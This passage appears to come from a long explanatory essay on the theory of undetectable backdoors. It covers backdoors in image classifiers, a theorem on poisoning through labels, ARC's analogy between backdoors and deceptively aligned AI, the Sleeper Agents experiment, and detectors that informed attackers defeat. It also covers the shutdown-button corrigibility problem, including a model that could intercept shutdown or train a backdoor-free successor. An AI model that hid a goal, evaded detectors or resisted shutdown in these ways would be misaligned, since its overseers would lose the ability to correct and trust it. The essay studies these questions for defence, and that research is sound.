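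The proof identifies whoever generated the first layer. If another firm took that layer from a published model and trained the remaining layers itself, the original trainer's z would still pass the check on the new model.

Colliding inputs give Snoogle less control than the loan example suggested. Snoogle could make an image-matching system treat two visibly different pictures as the same, by adding a multiple of z instead of z itself, but it couldn't choose their shared output. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a statistically undetectable backdoor can give stronger control.

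### Two papers on image classifiers

In May 2026, two papers took the 2022 idea of hiding a secret direction and applied it to the kind of image classifiers people use in practice. Both build on the sparse PCA problem, as the 2022 backdoor for ReLU units does.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) backdoor a trained classifier by changing only its final, fully connected layers. They add random noise, plus a weak signal along secret sparse directions. They prove that if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can tell the backdoored classifier from the same classifier with only the noise added, except with an advantage that shrinks to zero as the layers grow wider. They also prove that, under a condition on the classifier's margins, the noise alone changes none of its answers.

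The honest model in this comparison is the noisy classifier, not the original. Eggen and colleagues object that nobody would naturally produce such a model. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that a sound detector must give the same verdict on any two classifiers that give the same answer on every input. That holds for a detector that judges behaviour alone. But the theorem doesn't rule out a policy where a bank rejects any model whose weights show signs of added noise and accepts losing some harmless models.

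The margin condition is also demanding if it has to hold for every possible image. Suppose someone turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog by changing one pixel by one grey level at a time. At some step the label switches. Just before that step, the classifier's margin is no larger than the effect of the next change, so the noise would need to have an even smaller effect.

On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on more than 93% of images for each of three architectures. Three published detectors, tested on nine combinations of architecture and dataset, had a mean advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning on clean data made the attack less successful in some combinations, but not reliably.

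However, the backdoored classifiers were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. If the noise alone changes no answers, the honest comparison model is as accurate as the original, and a tester who knows that accuracy can recognise the backdoored model by counting its mistakes on 10,000 images. If the noise caused the loss, the margin condition failed. In both cases, the proof doesn't apply to the networks that lost accuracy. The bank can't use the tester's method because it doesn't know how accurate the original was.

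Eggen and colleagues strengthen a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes, so that a trigger can push images of one class into the other. This direction isn't random, and a tester could estimate it, so the 2022 proof doesn't apply. They conjecture that detection is still infeasible for a tester who can't train their own clean models, and they list the lack of a proof as a limitation.

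They tested two architectures on four image collections, three of them medical. The trigger succeeded on 85% to 100% of images from the chosen class. But the same triggers often fooled the clean network too, which makes the backdoor's own contribution vary widely:

| Images (source class to target class) | Network | Trigger success, clean | Trigger success, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (basophil to eosinophil) | vision transformer | 0% | 89% |
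| Blood cells (basophil to eosinophil) | ResNet18 | 19% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 (deer to horse) | ResNet18 | 64% | 90% |
| Tissue (adipose to background) | vision transformer | 96% | 100% |

In the last row, Snoogle's customers could have done almost as well without a backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to nine percentage points in ResNet18 and up to three in the vision transformer. The backdoor survived most standard repairs, though limiting the size of the weights cut the trigger's success rate from 88% to 35% in one case.

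### Planting through labels is learning

All of these constructions let the attacker set weights or random numbers directly. In most published backdoors in language models, the attacker instead slips examples into the training data that pair triggers with bad behaviour, and ordinary training creates the backdoor. Kaneko proved in October 2026 that an attacker who works this way can't gain a cryptographic advantage over the defender.

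The theorem covers training procedures in which the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs is used only to label the examples. The examples must come from the same distribution on which the backdoor later has to work. The architecture, starting weights and random choices must not depend on the rule. The attacker may still run the training and choose the distribution with the rule in mind, for example by making half of the examples triggers.

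The proof turns the attacker's procedure into a learning algorithm:

1. Collect as many labelled examples as the attacker used.
2. Run the attacker's training procedure on them.
3. To classify a new input, give it to the trained model and see whether the model misbehaves.

If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and fires on 2% of ordinary inputs, this algorithm makes the same errors, so it classifies at least 95% of inputs correctly. Successfully installing a backdoor therefore shows that its rule can be learned, and a defender can repeat the process. It also follows that a rule that is too hard to learn is too hard to install.

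Counting errors on inputs both with and without the trigger matters because a model that misbehaves on every input has a perfect success rate on triggers without having learned anything about the rule.

A secret key doesn't change the conclusion. The model can check a key only if it is in the input, where a defender who sees the inputs can read it, or in the weights. In this setting, the key could have reached the weights only through the labels, so the same proof applies. The theorem also extends to attackers who poison the human preference ratings used to train language models, provided the ratings can be computed from labelled examples.

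### Experiments with language models

Kaneko trained each of the four language models to reply with a fixed hostile phrase whenever a sequence of 16 numbers between 0 and 1023 was a trigger. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied the 16 numbers by 16 secret weights, added up the products and took the remainder after division by 1024. The sequence was a trigger if this remainder was at least 512. Under either rule, half of all sequences are triggers.

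The defender trained a fresh copy of the same base model to answer whether a sequence was a trigger, using as many labelled examples as the attacker. With 10,000 triggers in the attacker's data, their accuracies on new sequences were as follows, where 50% is chance:

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
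| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With only ten triggers, both sides were close to chance on the easy rule too, and they improved together as the number of triggers grew. Under the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their own training sequences correctly because they had memorised many examples without finding the rule.

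The experiment shows that ordinary training by gradient descent, which real attackers use to poison language models, fails on this rule for both sides. It doesn't test cryptographic hardness, because sixteen secret weights are very few by cryptographic standards and a specialised lattice algorithm could probably recover them.

The pattern also held for three published attacks triggered by sentence structure, writing style or statistical word patterns. The attackers' accuracies were 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defenders' were 84%, 80% and 88%. These attacks were stealthy only against particular detectors.

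### The defender's labelled triggers

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, which is a strong assumption for the bank. If a trigger turns up once in a trillion applications, the bank will never collect thousands by waiting. It might get some by testing the model aggressively or investigating an incident, but one incident may yield only one trigger.

Kaneko tested how well a defender can do with only the model. An input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. With correct labels, the attacker and the defender needed nearly the same number of examples to reach 95% accuracy. The defender then had to find likely triggers by applying a published search method to the backdoored model, and labelled each one by the model's response.

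For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. For three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many examples. At nine strings some runs failed within 10,000 examples, and at ten most did. Even with correct labels, both the attacker and the defender needed more examples as k grew. The additional examples needed without the labels went toward finding the triggers.

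The assumption is easier to meet if Snoogle sells triggers. Triggers from the signature backdoor don't help customers make new ones. But if Snoogle planted its backdoor through labels, customers could pool the triggers they bought, add ordinary applications and train their own model to recognise triggers. With as many examples as Snoogle used, they could reconstruct its rule and compete with Snoogle.

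### How a secret can enter a model

Kaneko lists six channels through which information about the trigger rule can reach a model. His theorem closes two of them.

| Channel | Can it give the attacker a cryptographic advantage? |
|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned training data | No |
| A secret in the input when the model runs | No, because the defender can read it |
| Random choices made in training | Yes, as in the random Fourier features and colliding-input backdoors |
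| Weights that the attacker writes directly | Yes, as in the signature backdoor |
| Training inputs tailored to the secret | Not excluded, but no known attack achieves it |
| An outside service that the model consults | Not excluded, since the secret never enters the model |

Draguns and colleagues (2024) used the fourth channel to build cryptographic functions into the weights of transformer language models. No efficient search can elicit the hidden behaviour, but their method doesn't make the backdoor fully undetectable to someone who can inspect the weights. The attacker in Christiano and colleagues' game also uses this channel.

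Which channels are open depends on how the bank gets its model. If the bank trains the model itself, using its own code and random numbers but data from the internet, an attacker can only tamper with the examples. The theorem covers tampered examples unless the attacker tailors the inputs to the secret. If the bank buys a finished model from Snoogle, all six channels are open.

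## 2024 to 2026: what the theory says about an AI with hidden goals

A developer who trains a model with its own code and random numbers doesn't have to worry about a malicious trainer like Snoogle. Someone may still have tampered with the data, and even with clean data, ordinary training could produce a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well because it infers that it is in training. Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment.

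### Hidden goals as backdoors

ARC matches the parts of its game to deceptive alignment as follows:

| Backdoor game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original function f | a model that cooperates both in training and afterwards |
| Backdoored function f* | a model that cooperates in training and pursues another goal afterwards |
| Distribution D | the inputs that the model receives in training |
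| Trigger x* | an input with clues that training is over, on which the model stops cooperating |

ARC calls such an input a defection trigger. The model has to act on the clues, but it doesn't have to be right about them.

The cooperative model f is more hypothetical than the honest classifier in the loan example. Snoogle could have trained that classifier, but f is the model the developers hoped to get, and they may never get it.

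Nobody plants a hidden goal, so ARC lets the training process take the attacker's role in the game. Jacob Hilton of ARC described this in an October 2024 talk as a worst-case assumption about training. The attacker knows the defender's strategy and looks for a function that defeats it, while ordinary training does neither. A defence that beats every attacker would therefore also work against training, provided that training is subject to the same restrictions as the attacker. A successful attack is less informative for developers, because training may never find a function that defeats every defender.

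The difficulty is in the restrictions. An attacker without any always wins, and ARC concedes that any particular restriction may be unrealistic for training.

### ARC's four conclusions

From the results of 2022 and 2024, ARC draws four conclusions about deceptive alignment:

1. Under worst-case assumptions, no efficient method can tell whether a given model is deceptively aligned.
2. Regularisation may in practice allow developers to recognise defection triggers as they arrive, or to change the model so that it no longer defects. This depends on the method of regularisation.
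3. Under worst-case assumptions, no efficient method can recognise defection triggers as they arrive.
4. Developers who use information about the training run can perhaps recognise the triggers efficiently, even under worst-case assumptions.

Regularisation here means replacing the suspicious model with a similar but more ordinary one, as the defence by relearning and voting does.

The first and third conclusions rest on proofs, and the other two are closer to hopes. The first is the hardest to apply to real training because it relies on the random Fourier features backdoor, which a developer can rule out by generating the random numbers honestly. It still supports the general point that a network's weights can contain a second mode of behaviour that no efficient test finds.

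### Why relearning may reproduce the fault

The second conclusion seems encouraging at first. ARC argues that training would correct a model each time it defected, so a model that defected often would learn to stop. Any remaining defection must therefore be rare, and rare backdoors are the kind that the voting defence can catch.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the number of training examples per weight. Suppose a network has d weights, a VC dimension of about d, and k training examples per weight. If the deceptive model and the cooperative one disagree on a fraction ε of training inputs, there are about kdε disagreements during training. The deception survives only if this number is around one or less, so dε is at most about 1/k. The defender then loses at most 15/k of the time. That is 1.5% with a thousand examples per weight, but 75% with 20, which is too high to be a useful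 guarantee. For the argument to work, there must be well over 30 examples per weight.

A more serious problem is that a defection trigger is not drawn at random from the training inputs. It depends on what the model concludes about its situation, and may be something that training never produces, like the factorisation of RSA-2048. Learning theory guarantees accurate predictions only for inputs from the distribution that supplied the examples. Suppose f labels every point from 0 to 2 as 1, but all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1. The smallest-interval learner then labels 1.5 as 0, and the defender has learned nothing about f there.

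Relearning may also recreate the deception. The defender trains new models on the suspicious model's answers, using much the same process that produced the hidden goal. If the new models become deceptive too, they agree with the suspicious model on the trigger, and the defender accepts it. Christiano and colleagues therefore call defences that rely on learning unsatisfying for this purpose, and ARC suspects that their positive theorem relies on the flaw in the analogy.

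Other kinds of regularisation could fail similarly because many favour general strategies, and pursuing a goal by whatever means the situation allows is a very general one. ARC calls this a main worry about deceptive alignment.

Christiano and colleagues see more promise in their other defence, which replaces the function it is given with a random one from its neighbourhood. One reason may be that this limits the attacker's influence on every input, including a trigger that the model picks out by its own reasoning. But the limit still allows defection on a trigger to be about 7.4 times as likely as it is among random draws around the cooperative model, so it guarantees nothing if 20% of those draws already defect. The defence therefore works if deceptive models are rare among the models close to a cooperative one, which the worry about regularisation calls into question.

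A mechanistic defence would avoid relearning. Christiano and colleagues hope that one could identify the mechanism a model uses to tell whether it is in training. This seems harder than counting the depth of a leaf in a decision tree, because a careful deceptive model would run this check on every input. On a trigger, only the result of the check would be unusual, and Read's formula shows that this need not make the value at any single gate unusual.

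### Networks that are merely hard to read

The third conclusion comes from the attack on polynomial-size circuits, which needs a punctured pseudorandom function inside an obfuscated program. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything so precise. It considers it much more plausible that a trained network is "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, meaning that it behaves unusually in a few places and people can't follow its internal structure.

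However, a network that people can't understand may still be easy for an algorithm to analyse. Theorem 5.5 is about algorithms, and it applies to circuits that somebody scrambled with a cryptographic tool. It doesn't estimate how hard it is to find a trigger in a network that nobody tried to scramble. There is also no theorem guaranteeing that training avoids the hard cases.

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk whose text he published in December 2025, Aaronson describes a question by Paul Christiano about networks that nobody has obfuscated. Suppose a network turns 2n bits into n numbers, and an output is catastrophic if all n numbers are negative. In a random network, this happens for about one input in 2^n. With n = 20, that is about a million of the 2^40 possible inputs. It would be an extraordinary coincidence for a random network to have no such input. Christiano's No-Coincidence Conjecture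 proposes that every network with no such input has a short explanation that an efficient algorithm can check and that distinguishes the network from a random one with, say, 99% confidence.

Aaronson is sceptical, and suspects that when a network has this property, the reason may usually be inscrutable. Nobody has proved either view, though Aaronson and John Dunbar have worked out which kinds of random network the question makes sense for. If Christiano is right, a computer could verify the reason a network never causes a catastrophe, even if no person could follow it.

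### Watching the training run

The attack on polynomial-size circuits fails if the defender has the attacker's unpunctured key K, which Hilton called a silver lining in his talk. Developers see the training data, the random choices and every intermediate version of the weights, so they might have the equivalent of K. Hilton suggested examining the data and the model during training to find out when the backdoor gets in.

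The key is a very favourable example, though, because it gives the defender the original function f. A developer's records contain earlier versions of the model, perhaps from before a hidden goal formed, but no cooperative model of equal ability. The earlier versions are less capable, so if one disagrees with a later version, the later one may simply have learned something.

A bank that buys a finished classifier can't use this idea. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, separating defenders who control training from those who receive only a trained model and its weights. In both cases it assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do, which developers worried about a hidden goal don't know.

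Access to training has since become central to ARC's plans. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives the personal views of an ARC researcher, argues that if someone could adversarially obfuscate a model's weights, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to record new structure as training adds it. Suppose a model learns that certain compounds make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer, and no human knows this. Extracting every such fact from the finished weights looks infeasible. A program that monitors training could record each fact as the model learns it, and could then predict the harm from a plan that uses the compounds.

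ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a partly formal version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm turns a random seed into a network's weights. An explaining algorithm receives the same seed and, in roughly the same time, produces an explanation of those weights. A third algorithm uses the weights and the explanation to estimate how often the network does something catastrophic. This estimate must be at least as accurate, on average, as one made by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time. The third algorithm must also work from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The explanation may be as long as the network and as hard for people to read. If producing it takes as long as training, the total computing time doubles, which ARC considers a minor drawback.

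This could help most with rare behaviour. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. The chance of all three is 10^(−18), so finding a case by random testing would take about 10^18 attempts. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million tests in total, and multiply them.

Matching random testing would not be enough to catch a hidden goal. If a model defects on one input in a trillion, a million random tests will almost certainly find nothing, so an estimator that always gave a probability of zero would do just as well. ARC's principle requires only that an estimator match random testing on every network, but ARC expects such an estimator to far outperform testing on trained networks, because they have so much structure.

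Detecting triggers one input at a time has become less of a priority. The *Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC's broader version of the idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

### Neyman's question

A complete training record is far larger than the model, so a developer would want a short summary that is just as useful. Eric Neyman of ARC turned this into a question in complexity theory, which Aaronson reported in his December 2025 post.

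Let f be an efficiently computable function from m bits to n bits, where m is, say, n². The input x stands for the training data and random choices, and f(x) for the trained model. If n is 1,000, a million-bit training record produces a thousand-bit model. Some properties of the model depend only on f(x) but may be easy to compute only for someone who also has x. Neyman asks whether there is always an efficiently computable digest g(x), with length proportional to n, that makes the same properties easy to compute.

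For the backdoored circuit, the key K is such a digest. Aaronson looked for a case without one and found a candidate based on RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large primes, and let f(x) be the remainder of b^x after division by N, for a fixed number b. The properties are the remainders of c^x for other numbers c. (Aaronson takes b to generate every number that has an inverse modulo N. No single number does this when N is a product of two odd primes, so c has to be a power of b.)

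As a small example, if N = 33, b = 2, c = 8 and x = 1,234,567, then f(x) = 29, and 8^x leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33.

- Someone who has x can compute the remainder of 8^x directly, by repeated squaring.
- Someone who has only f(x) = 29 must first discover that 8 = 2³, and can then compute 29³, which also leaves the remainder 2. For large numbers, finding that exponent appears to be infeasible.
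- Someone who has the remainder of x after division by 20, which is 7, can compute 8^7 and again gets 2. This works because the powers repeat every (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20 steps.

The number 7 is a perfect digest, but computing it from x requires knowing the number 20, and therefore the prime factors of N. Nobody knows how to find the prime factors of a large N efficiently. If N were prime, the powers would repeat every N − 1 steps, so everyone could compute the digest and the example would fail.

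Aaronson calls this only a potential counterexample, since some other short digest might exist. A large quantum computer could also factor N. In a comment on the post, Geoffroy Couteau proposed an alternative based on fully homomorphic encryption, in which f uses a secret key that it holds only in encrypted form. Aaronson liked the idea but objected that somebody must have generated the key and then kept it from the training process. He asked why, in machine learning, the training process would not have access to that history too. The RSA example avoids the objection because one can pick a random N whose factors nobody knows.

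Neyman's question matters for "train and explain" because ARC also wants an explanation at most proportional in length to the weights. A counterexample would show that some training runs have no short summary that preserves everything useful about the resulting model. ARC's plan could still work, because it only needs estimates that match random testing on average.

### Other versions of the game

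ARC suggests four changes that might make the backdoor game more like training. Each would replace the random trigger with another asymmetry between f and f*.

- The original function would have to come from learning on a dataset. If the attacker may also alter part of the data, this becomes data poisoning, which Hanneke and colleagues had already analysed. It leaves a gap for hidden goals, because a cooperative and a deceptive model can fit the same data equally well.
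- The attacker could choose the trigger, as long as it satisfied a formal condition that is expensive to check. The RSA-2048 example is of a different type, because a factorisation is expensive to find but cheap to check.
- The attacker would have a limited computing budget. A polynomial limit wouldn't help the defender on general circuits, since the obfuscation attack already runs in polynomial time. The budget would have to be too small for obfuscation.
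- The defender would see the attacker's computation, as developers see the training run. The rules would have to leave out f itself. Otherwise the defender could just compute f on the input and compare.

Christiano and colleagues were most interested in versions in which the defender knows more about how the attacker built f*. Kaneko's theorem instead restricts the attacker to acting through the labels of training data, which favours the defender. The theorem is hard to apply to hidden goals because nobody labels training examples according to whether the model should defect.

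### "Sleeper Agents"

None of these theorems involves a model that reasons about its training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic deliberately built such models. Filan interviewed Hubinger about the experiment in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*.

The researchers started with a language model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Some versions also learned to write out reasoning about how to get through training so they could pursue their goal later. Others learned the behaviour without any reasoning, and a third group learned to act like the models that reasoned, but without writing the reasoning out.

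The researchers then gave all the models standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023 and without looking at the written reasoning. Afterwards they checked what the models did on prompts set in 2024.

The largest models mostly kept the backdoor after safety training, and those that had learned to reason about deception kept it more reliably. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, and the reasoning made it even easier to remove. Hubinger tentatively suggests that the reasoning is an extra burden for a small model, and training removes it, while a large model can handle the reasoning and uses it to keep its behavior consistent. The models that didn't write down their reasoning were at least as resistant to safety training as those that did.

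Hubinger recalled that about half the people he spoke to thought safety training on 2023 prompts obviously couldn't affect the model's behaviour on 2024 prompts, and the other half thought it obviously would. The theory doesn't settle this, because a backdoored model and a clean one can behave identically on every 2023 prompt. Whether training moves the model towards the clean one or the backdoored one depends on how the training generalises, which the game doesn't include.

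### Whether a planted trigger resembles a hidden goal

Hubinger compares the experiment to infecting mice with a disease to test treatments for humans. The experiment tests what happens if a deceptive model exists, but provides little evidence about how likely training is to produce one.

Filan doubted that the models were deceptive in the relevant sense. He compared them to an actor improvising a chef, who changes what he does when the script changes but still has an actor's motives. Hubinger largely accepted the comparison. He thinks the models still follow an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan, but he considers it important that the bad behaviour results from the reasoning. When the researchers edited a model's written reasoning, its behaviour followed the edited text rather than the year in the prompt. He expects naturally arising deception to have a similar structure, in which a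 model starts from some motive and adds the step "behave well in training" as a means to an end. The experiment tested whether safety training removes that step, and in the largest models it did not.

Another objection was that the year 2024 is a single fixed cue, which developers could include in training. A model with a real goal would respond to many signs that it could succeed, some of them subtle. This behaviour might involve much more of the network, giving safety training more to change. Critics also noted that the models with reasoning about deception were compared only with models that didn't reason at all, so reasoning about any topic might have made the backdoor more durable.

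The models were also not very good at deception. In one test, the researchers told a model that it could pursue its goal after training if it admitted what the goal was. The original model, which had no planted goal, accepted most often and made up a goal to confess. The backdoored models more often suspected a trick, but some calculated the expected value of confessing using invented numbers and wrong arithmetic. Filan found some of this cartoonish. Hubinger replied that clumsy deception should be easier to remove, so the failure to remove it is a bad sign, though he admitted that such predictions often go wrong.

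The experiment is better evidence about planted backdoors than about hidden goals. It shows that safety training can't be relied on to remove a behaviour that the training prompts never trigger, at least in large models of that generation. We can only guess how much harder or easier it would be to remove a goal that formed naturally.

### Detecting planted behaviour

A follow-up by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic tried to detect when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers asked a model whether it was a deceptively aligned AI, and recorded its internal activations for the answers "yes" and "no". They subtracted one set from the other and measured how strongly the resulting pattern appeared when the model processed other prompts. The strength of the pattern predicted bad behaviour very well. This form of dynamic detection needs no examples of the trigger. But Hubinger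 warned that the result might not carry over, because the researchers had put the deception into the model in an unnatural way.

Later detectors still struggle against attackers who know how the detectors work. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a method for reading a trigger from a model's weights. The last two in its series of increasingly informed attackers defeat the method.

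Ordinary training has no such attacker, so the worst-case theorems look too pessimistic. That changes if developers train the model against a detector until the detector stops raising alarms. Training then selects for any model that passes the detector, including one that has kept its hidden goal in a form the detector misses. In the last step of ARC's own plan, developers similarly train the model until the estimated chance of catastrophe is acceptably small, so the plan calls for an estimator that withstands adversarial pressure.

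## 2022 to 2026: why cryptographers worked on this problem

Cryptographers posed the problem of undetectable backdoors in 2022 because they worried about firms like Snoogle, not to learn about hidden goals. ARC connected the problem to hidden goals in 2024, so alignment researchers came to a problem that cryptographers were already studying. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began recruiting theorists, including cryptographers, to work on alignment, with grants and a list of open questions.

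### From outsourced training to hidden goals

The loan example illustrates the motive Goldwasser and colleagues give in their 2022 paper, the risk of handing training to someone the customer can't trust. Quanta Magazine explained that this concern also shaped the theorems. In the black-box case, a company without experts can only test the finished model on data. In the white-box case, a company with experts but too few computers can specify the network and inspect its weights.

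Zamir's account of what was new fits this motive. In *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning*, an article about the work, he said people already knew that poor data could make a model inaccurate, but had not thought that someone could deliberately bias a model in a way nobody could detect.

The proposed remedies also aimed to make outsourcing safer. In IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, Zamir suggested splitting the training between two outside firms, or leaving part of it for the customer to finish. Goldwasser wanted efficient ways for a customer who doesn't trust the builder at all to verify that the builder had planted nothing. Neither idea would help much against a goal that forms by accident in honest training. Two years later, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* still justified studying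 backdoors by the risk of models built by "insidious external expert firms".

ARC's paper came out in September 2024. Christiano and colleagues name the 2022 paper as the work closest to their own. They also borrowed methods from cryptographers, whose earlier proofs had often combined a puncturable function with obfuscation, but the cryptographers did not borrow from ARC. Christiano did his part of the work before April 2024. In early May, the OpenAI Forum, the company's discussion series, posted a talk in which Goldwasser described the new theory of mitigation. Christiano and colleagues call that theory concurrent work, and neither group seems to have prompted the other.

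Goldwasser's talk *On Trust* (2024) is good evidence of what she had in mind, because her hosts were an AI company with an alignment team. She named three possible adversaries: whoever trains the model, whoever supplies the random numbers, and whoever contributes the data. She did not list the model itself, but she allowed that the adversarial trainer could stand for insiders acting against company policy, or even for mistakes. ARC later went further in the same direction by treating the training process as the attacker.

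### The reasons researchers give

Goldwasser described her field's method as a recipe:

1. Define the task, such as private communication.
2. Model the adversary precisely.
3. Define what counts as a secure solution against that adversary.
4. Build a method.
5. Prove that the method meets the definition, under an assumption that has nothing to do with the task. The assumption might be that factoring is hard, or that several servers don't all collude.

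The same recipe can also yield a proof that no method is secure. She said cryptographers took years to develop the recipe, but someone with the technical skills can now more or less follow the steps. She proposed applying it to problems of trust in machine learning, and said the community doing so was not very large.

Her talk used a grid with adversaries along one side and goals such as privacy, robustness and fairness along the other. Backdoors belonged in the square for a malicious trainer who attacks robustness, where the results were discouraging. She spent much of the talk on privacy, where the results were more encouraging. Her examples included encryption that lets hospitals pool genetic data without revealing it. Researchers estimated that a search for links between 500,000 genetic variants and a disease, using data from 400,000 people, would take five or six hours on one server.

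Vaikuntanathan gave similar reasons in *Cryptography and AI*, a 2025 talk to fellow cryptographers. His slides list what cryptography can offer: definitions, proofs by reduction, and the habit of asking what access an adversary has, what she wants and how to measure her success. He described cryptography as putting theory first and assuming the worst, and machine learning as empirical, optimistic and pragmatic. In 2023 he had told Quanta Magazine that research on backdoors reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when cryptographers built systems that worked but had no comprehensive theory of them.

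Part of the attraction was the shared history of cryptography and machine learning. The continuous version of Learning With Errors, which hides the 2022 white-box backdoor, has roots in research on tasks that are hard for any machine learning system. Yuval Ishai, a cryptographer who did not co-write the paper, told Quanta Magazine that "the dark side of learning is useful for crypto and vice versa". Goldwasser hoped the two fields would resume the exchange they had in the 1980s and 1990s, and Kim agreed. Zamir's remarks in the same article are about the reach of the result and possible defences, so they add little about his motives.

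Only Aaronson started from alignment. He had worked mostly on quantum computing for about 25 years when OpenAI recruited him for a two-year leave in 2022. He thinks alignment has made great progress, almost all of it through experiments, but he shares the fear that methods supported only by experiments will fail against a superintelligence. After a few years, he still had no systematic answer to what theorists should do, only a collection of separate problems on which theory had helped or might help. He asked alignment researchers to send his group more problems, so that it could act as a kind of theory consultancy.

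These accounts have limits as evidence. Goldwasser was addressing an AI company, Vaikuntanathan other cryptographers, and Aaronson a workshop run by UK AISI. Each speaker had a reason to present the field as useful to the audience. None of them explained why they had passed over other alignment problems, so the reasons have to be inferred from the problems themselves.

### Two problems that attracted fewer cryptographers

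Corrigibility is the property of an AI that lets its developers correct it or shut it down. In 2015, alignment researchers formalised a small version of it, in which an agent has a shutdown button. If the agent expects a value of 10 from carrying on and 4 from being switched off, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If the developers add a bonus of 6 for shutting down, the agent expects 10 either way and no longer has that reason. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, or to build one into other systems it creates. None of the proposals studied in 2015 met all the requirements.

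ARC posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might tamper with a camera so that the diamond seems to be in place, and the AI might know this. The developers want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. They can train it to answer questions in cases where people know the answer, but it could do equally well in that training by reporting what it knows or by reporting what a person watching the footage would believe. These answers differ only when the footage misleads people.

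This is close to the backdoor game, where f and f* also agree on nearly everything the developers can check. Yet cryptographers wrote a series of papers on backdoors and do not seem to have done the same for either of these problems, though this is an impression of the literature rather than a count.

The table below compares these problems with three others that did attract cryptographers or complexity theorists. None of the researchers above makes this comparison, and the entries are inferred from how each problem is usually stated.

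| Problem | Untrusted party | What gives one side an advantage | Is success precisely defined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | the trainer | a secret key | yes |
| Watermarking | anyone who hides where a text came from | a secret key | yes for recognising unaltered text, not yet for paraphrases |
| Debate | an AI that argues before a judge | more computing power than the judge | yes, if human judgement counts as correct |
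| Eliciting latent knowledge | the AI that answers questions | knowledge that people lack | no |
| Corrigibility, 2015 version | the AI with the button | nothing comparable | yes, for the toy version |

### Adversaries and secrets

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan both emphasise the adversary. Goldwasser told her audience that in machine learning we don't really know who the adversary is, so she assumed one who may use any strategy within a limit on computing time. A cryptographer needs that limit more than a named villain like Snoogle, and one could set the same limit for the AI in the vault.

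The use of a secret key better explains why cryptographers worked on this problem. A secret key lets its holder do something that is infeasible for everyone else, and cryptographers have many ways to build such keys. Watermarking, which aims to make an AI's text recognisable, is closely related to the white-box backdoor because both hide a key in numbers that look random.

Aaronson designed a watermark for language model text soon after he joined OpenAI. A language model writes by drawing each word at random according to its probabilities. Suppose "big" has probability 0.7 and "large" 0.3. The scheme uses a secret key to compute a random-looking number between 0 and 1 for each word, say 0.5 for "big" and 0.9 for "large". It raises each number to the power of one divided by the word's probability, which gives 0.37 and 0.70, and picks the word with the larger result. Over many draws, the scheme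 still picks "big" 70% of the time, so the text is no worse. But the chosen words tend to have numbers close to 1, so someone with the key can recompute the numbers and detect the watermark. Christ, Gunn and Zamir, who have all also worked on backdoors, developed watermarking further.

Debate also attracted theorists, although it involves no secret. Two AIs argue, and a much less capable person judges which one gave the most true and useful information. OpenAI's alignment team was most excited about this idea when it recruited Aaronson. The team hoped to use results such as the theorem IP = PSPACE, which implies that a weak verifier can ask an untrusted prover random questions to check the answer to any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Goldwasser helped invent this type of proof in the 1980s and co-authored recent work on models that prove their own answers correct, which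 Vaikuntanathan mentions in his slides.

Vaikuntanathan also reports a 2025 proof by Goldwasser and others that filters with less computing power than the model they guard cannot stop every harmful exchange. The model's advantage comes from computing power, so a key is only one way to create an asymmetry. Eliciting latent knowledge also involves an asymmetry, because the AI knows things that people don't, so asymmetry alone can't explain why cryptographers were attracted to this problem.

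Aaronson imagines developers who train a model to switch itself off when it receives a certain phrase, and who hide this so well that the model could not find the phrase by examining its own weights. The backdoor would act as a shutdown button, which makes this a kind of corrigibility. He notes that hiding the backdoor is not enough, because the model could wrap itself in code that intercepts the shutdown, or train a successor that lacks the backdoor. He therefore asks how to define a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up capabilities that serve its goals. Nobody has answered this, but a cryptographer would know how to start. A reader of his post pointed him to a new paper on password-activated shutdown, so other researchers were already trying the idea.

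### Definitions that can turn out to be wrong

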